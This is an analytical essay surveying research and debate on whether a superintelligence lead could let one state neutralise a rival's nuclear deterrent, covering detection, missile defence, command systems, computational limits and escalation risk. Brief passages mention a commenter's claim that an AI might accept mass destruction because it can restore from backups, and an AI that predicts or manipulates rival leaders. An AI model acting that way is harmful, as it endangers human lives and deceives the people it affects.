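*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a sudden leap in military capability would not by itself give the first developer of superintelligence a decisive military advantage. The new capability would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. Even then, rivals that saw early enough where a project was heading could interfere before it succeeded.

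### The case that AGI could disarm a nuclear power

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. In Situational Awareness, he suggests that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, and that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories might also build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He does not estimate the cost of these measures or how long each would take.

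Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always build more than the defence can afford to stop. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defence would win instead.

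Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much of the work is engineering and paperwork. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration together make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the remaining costs, which include assembly, launches and purchased parts, by about two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale thinks parts could become much cheaper. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

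### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy thinks AI could most plausibly help find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, including sonar, instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellites that look for slight wakes on the surface. Pimpale adds to this list satellites that measure depth with pulses of light. In clear weather, they might detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Satellites would see each submarine only now and then, so underwater drones would have to follow it between sightings.

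Winter-Levy doubts that all this would work well enough. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which cannot stay out for long. Rivals could sabotage sensors near their coasts, jam signals, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find them all. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast would be less reassuring if AGI produced 20 years of military progress in two.

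Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so tracking its submarines was not enough to disarm it.

Mobile launchers are a more promising target for AI. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training an AI to recognise them. Speed matters because a launcher keeps moving. If it can drive at speed v, then t hours after the last sighting it could be anywhere within an area of

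π(vt)²

A mobile launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres an hour after it was photographed, but within only about 50 after six minutes. AI that cut the time needed to process the image from an hour to six minutes would shrink the search area a hundredfold, though roads and terrain would limit where the launcher could go in either case.

The defender can exploit the same formula, since a launcher that drives twice as fast has four times the area to hide in. The defender can also use netting, tunnels and decoys, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's. In a crisis it could destroy some of the satellites, though that would be highly provocative.

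### Disabling command systems

An American president exercises authority over nuclear forces through nuclear command, control and communications, as Shanahan explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. If an attacker could cut the communication links, the weapons might survive but never receive an order to fire. Rodriguez, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, summarises her guests' view that this may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where missiles cannot reach them, but they still need communication networks.

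Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear weapons themselves are old technology and are not on a network that anyone could hack. The systems that transmit launch orders are a more likely target. Countries can disconnect these systems from outside networks much more thoroughly than they do now, but some orders, particularly those to submarines, have to travel by radio.

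Fearon, in the Perry World House collection, adds that disabling communications would protect the attacker only until the links were restored, so it would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. Delaney considers a more speculative attack, in which miniature drones set off small explosions to block missile launch mechanisms. He thinks this would probably leave dozens of warheads available for retaliation. A cyberattack would also be hard to trust, because testing it on the real target beforehand would risk discovery.

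### Intercepting missiles

A leader with good missile defences would not have to destroy every weapon on the ground. A missile is easiest to hit just after launch, when it is slow and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But interceptors in orbit circle the whole planet, so few are close enough to hit a missile when it launches. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit.

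Even at Pimpale's hypothetical price of $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million, compared with $1 million for the missile in his example. The two sides would spend the same only if an interceptor cost about $600. Real intercontinental missiles cost much more than $1 million, which helps the defence, and the same interceptors could deal with several missiles launched from different parts of the world. But a rival could launch many missiles from one area at once, and the leader would then need far more interceptors overhead.

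Missile defence would be most useful against the few weapons that survived a first strike. China has about 600 warheads. The table assumes that China could launch all of them and that each survives the strike and gets past the defences independently of the others.

| Warheads the strike destroys | Survivors the defences stop | Warheads expected to land | Chance that at least one lands |
|---|---|---|---|
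| 95% | None | 30 | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 90% | 3 | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 6% |

A very good strike and a very good defence together achieve much more than either alone, but the attacker needs both to be 99 percent effective to cut the risk of any warhead landing to 6 percent. In practice, warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together. This makes it more likely that none would land, but if one submarine escaped, dozens might get through.

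A rival could also avoid missile defences altogether. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross oceans, and Fearon thinks Russian worries about American missile defence were part of the reason.

### Fearon's case against a first strike

Fearon accepts that AGI could improve the odds that a first strike would succeed. But he argues that no government could know those odds well enough to act on them, because the attack would have thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it.

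Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the American president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe this and then, if the planned attack was nuclear, whether to launch hundreds or thousands of weapons based on that claim.

How sure the president would need to be depends on the stakes. Suppose success would bring a gain of G and failure a loss of L. Attacking is better than doing nothing only if the probability of success is greater than

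L / (G + L)

If losing several cities is 50 times as bad as a strategic monopoly is good, the president needs to be more than 98 percent sure of success. A ruler who considered failure only twice as bad as success is good would need to be 67 percent sure. In the discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a commenter suggests that an AI might accept enormous destruction because it could restore itself from backups. The essay's author replies that authoritarian rulers may also accept more damage than democratic ones.

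This calculation also assumes that doing nothing is safe. A government that expected its rival to disarm it next year might attack at much worse odds. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of. Viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and people still died of them. They also compare speculation about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas' speculation about how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a good reason not to rule out a successful first strike. But a president would have to decide before knowing whether the AI's plan would work, so Fearon's point about confidence still applies unless the AI has earned extraordinary trust.

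### What computational and physical limits prove

RAND's Edward Geist goes further than Fearon. According to Fearon, Geist argues from theoretical computer science in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AGI certainly could not solve the "sensor fusion" problem that a disarming strike would involve. Sensor fusion means combining readings from different sensors, including working out which readings come from the same object.

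If two sensors each detect the same 20 objects, there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, ways to match up their readings. A standard algorithm can still find the best match in a fraction of a second, so a large number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. With a third sensor, the number of ways rises to (20!)², or about 6 × 10^36, and the general problem for three or more sensors is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem efficiently. This would be true of any reasoner, as reggieraye points out in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, although a superintelligence might have better shortcuts than ours.

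This result leaves a lot open, because it concerns the hardest cases, and an attacker may face an easier one. Finding the shortest route through many cities is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. The result also concerns only perfect solutions, and good approximate ones are often easy to find. An attacker can also make the problem easier by collecting better data, since one distinctive reading may rule out most of the possible matches.

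But approximate solutions are less useful for a disarming strike than for most other purposes. A delivery company can tolerate a route that is 1 percent too long, but an attacker that finds 99 percent of 600 warheads has missed six. Even the best match may be wrong if the readings are poor.

Lack of information is a firmer limit than lack of computing power. If a decoy and a real launcher produce identical readings, an attacker can't use those readings to tell them apart, however intelligent its AI is. An attacker facing ten launchers among 90 such decoys would have to hit all 100 targets to be sure of destroying the launchers. A better sensor might reveal a difference, and the defender would then need better decoys. Geist expects AI to be good at deception and to act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence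 for Deterrence*. Geist's view is most convincing if the defender also has good AI, since the leader's AI might notice flaws in decoys that a weaker AI designed.

Geist and Alvin Moon's *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which they call a preliminary framework, discusses limits from both computational complexity and the laws of physics. Physical limits rule out particular methods more easily than they rule out a result. Radar cannot penetrate hundreds of metres of seawater, for example, but a drone could still follow a submarine out of port. Such arguments can show that no AI could find every hidden weapon under all circumstances, but not that an AI would fail to find all of one country's weapons on one particular day.

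### Whether a rival could restore its deterrent in time

A rival is vulnerable only if the leader's new system is ready before the rival has adapted. Counting from the day the leader starts work on it,

period of vulnerability = time until the rival notices + time the rival needs to respond − time the leader needs to field the system

The Trump administration estimated that its Golden Dome missile defence would take three years to build, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers optimistic. If a rival noticed such a project after six months and needed two years to build more missiles or other means of delivery, it would be ready six months before the defences were. But the leader might need only two months to start using an AI that can find mobile launchers in existing satellite images. If the rival noticed a year after that project began and then needed three months to deploy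 decoys, it would be vulnerable for 13 months.

Winter-Levy therefore worries more about hidden improvements in intelligence analysis than about large construction projects. But a leader could not easily use a secret capability to make threats. If the leader revealed that it could find all of a rival's launchers, the rival would hide them better. So the leader would gain little from the capability unless it attacked.

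A rival could also shorten its response time by building decoys or spreading its weapons out before it had any evidence that the leader could find them. Fearon mentions a suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Building more weapons would help the rival at first, but Pimpale expects the leader to win a long arms race if AI lets it add interceptors more cheaply than the rival can add missiles. The rival could instead try to sabotage the leader's AI, though Pimpale thinks this would work only before the gap became too large. He doubts a treaty would solve the problem, since the leader would have little reason to sign one.

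The outcome would probably differ between countries. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that China would keep its deterrent, because it could use its own AI industry to design new defences and weapons. Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it could do little with the extra time its deterrent gave it. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons and would be easier to disarm. This is one forum writer's judgement, but it makes sense because surviving a few more years helps a country much more if it can use them to catch up.

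Some quick ways to restore a deterrent are extremely dangerous because they would make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely. Goldstein and Salib discuss giving more people the authority to launch, in case drones assassinate the president. Countries might also build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone regularly stops them. A desperate state could threaten to set off a large stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent.

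A rival that doubted it could adapt in time might attack first. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if superintelligence would remove nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would have good reason to attack American data centres and chip plants before the United States built it, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to limit the risk of escalation. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the American project, or thought they could win the race themselves. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make an attack less likely, but they might also fail to protect their deterrent in time.

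### Secure but falling behind

Even if deterrence survived, it would secure a country against invasion, but not against everything an AGI leader could do. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons existed, a country like North Korea would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear weapons make it quite secure.

Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome has an advantage. China would presumably risk a great deal to prevent an American occupation of Beijing, but not to help a distant ally.

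An AGI leader could therefore still win wars over matters that its rivals cared about less. Goldstein and Salib expect it to fight more proxy wars, as these seldom lead to nuclear threats. They think that if China won the AGI race, the United States could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the globe. For example, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

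The leader might also make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. This strategy, known as salami-slicing, could eventually take away much of a rival's independence. It is risky because nobody knows which demand would provoke nuclear retaliation, perhaps not even the rival's own leaders. An AI that could predict or manipulate their decisions would reduce the risk, though the rival's leaders could ask their own AI for advice.

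Nuclear weapons also cannot keep an economy competitive. The Soviet Union had thousands of them when it collapsed, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that Russia could also collapse if the American and Chinese economies outgrew its own. But poverty does not always bring down a nuclear state, as North Korea's survival shows.

Deterrence does help a follower catch up. The leader can refuse to sell it chips but cannot bomb its data centres without risking retaliation, so the follower can continue to spy, imitate and do its own research for as long as its deterrent works. Whether it closes the gap depends on the economic and technological forces that Sytsma models.

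### Would the leader use its advantage?

The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Winter-Levy argues that American leaders held back because they did not think the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, and did not want another war or a reputation as the aggressor. But they also had few bombs and could not count on winning quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of their restraint came from principle. By the mid-1950s, the United States had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. It still did not attack, but by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated, at least against American allies in Europe.

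A country with a lead in AGI might have fewer scruples about a first strike if it killed fewer people. Pimpale cites work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on the accuracy of modern missiles, and thinks a strike with precise, low-yield weapons might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. An attack that disabled weapons without killing anyone would be even more tempting. The leading country might also feel more pressure to act than Truman did if it believed the next country to develop AGI could disarm it in turn.

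Disarming a rival would not be enough to make the lead permanent. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, yet failed to impose its political preferences on either country. To keep China from rebuilding its AI industry, the leader would have to monitor a country of 1.4 billion people for decades. AI surveillance and robot soldiers might make that possible with few human troops, but the leader would then have to trust those systems for as long as it wanted to stay in control.
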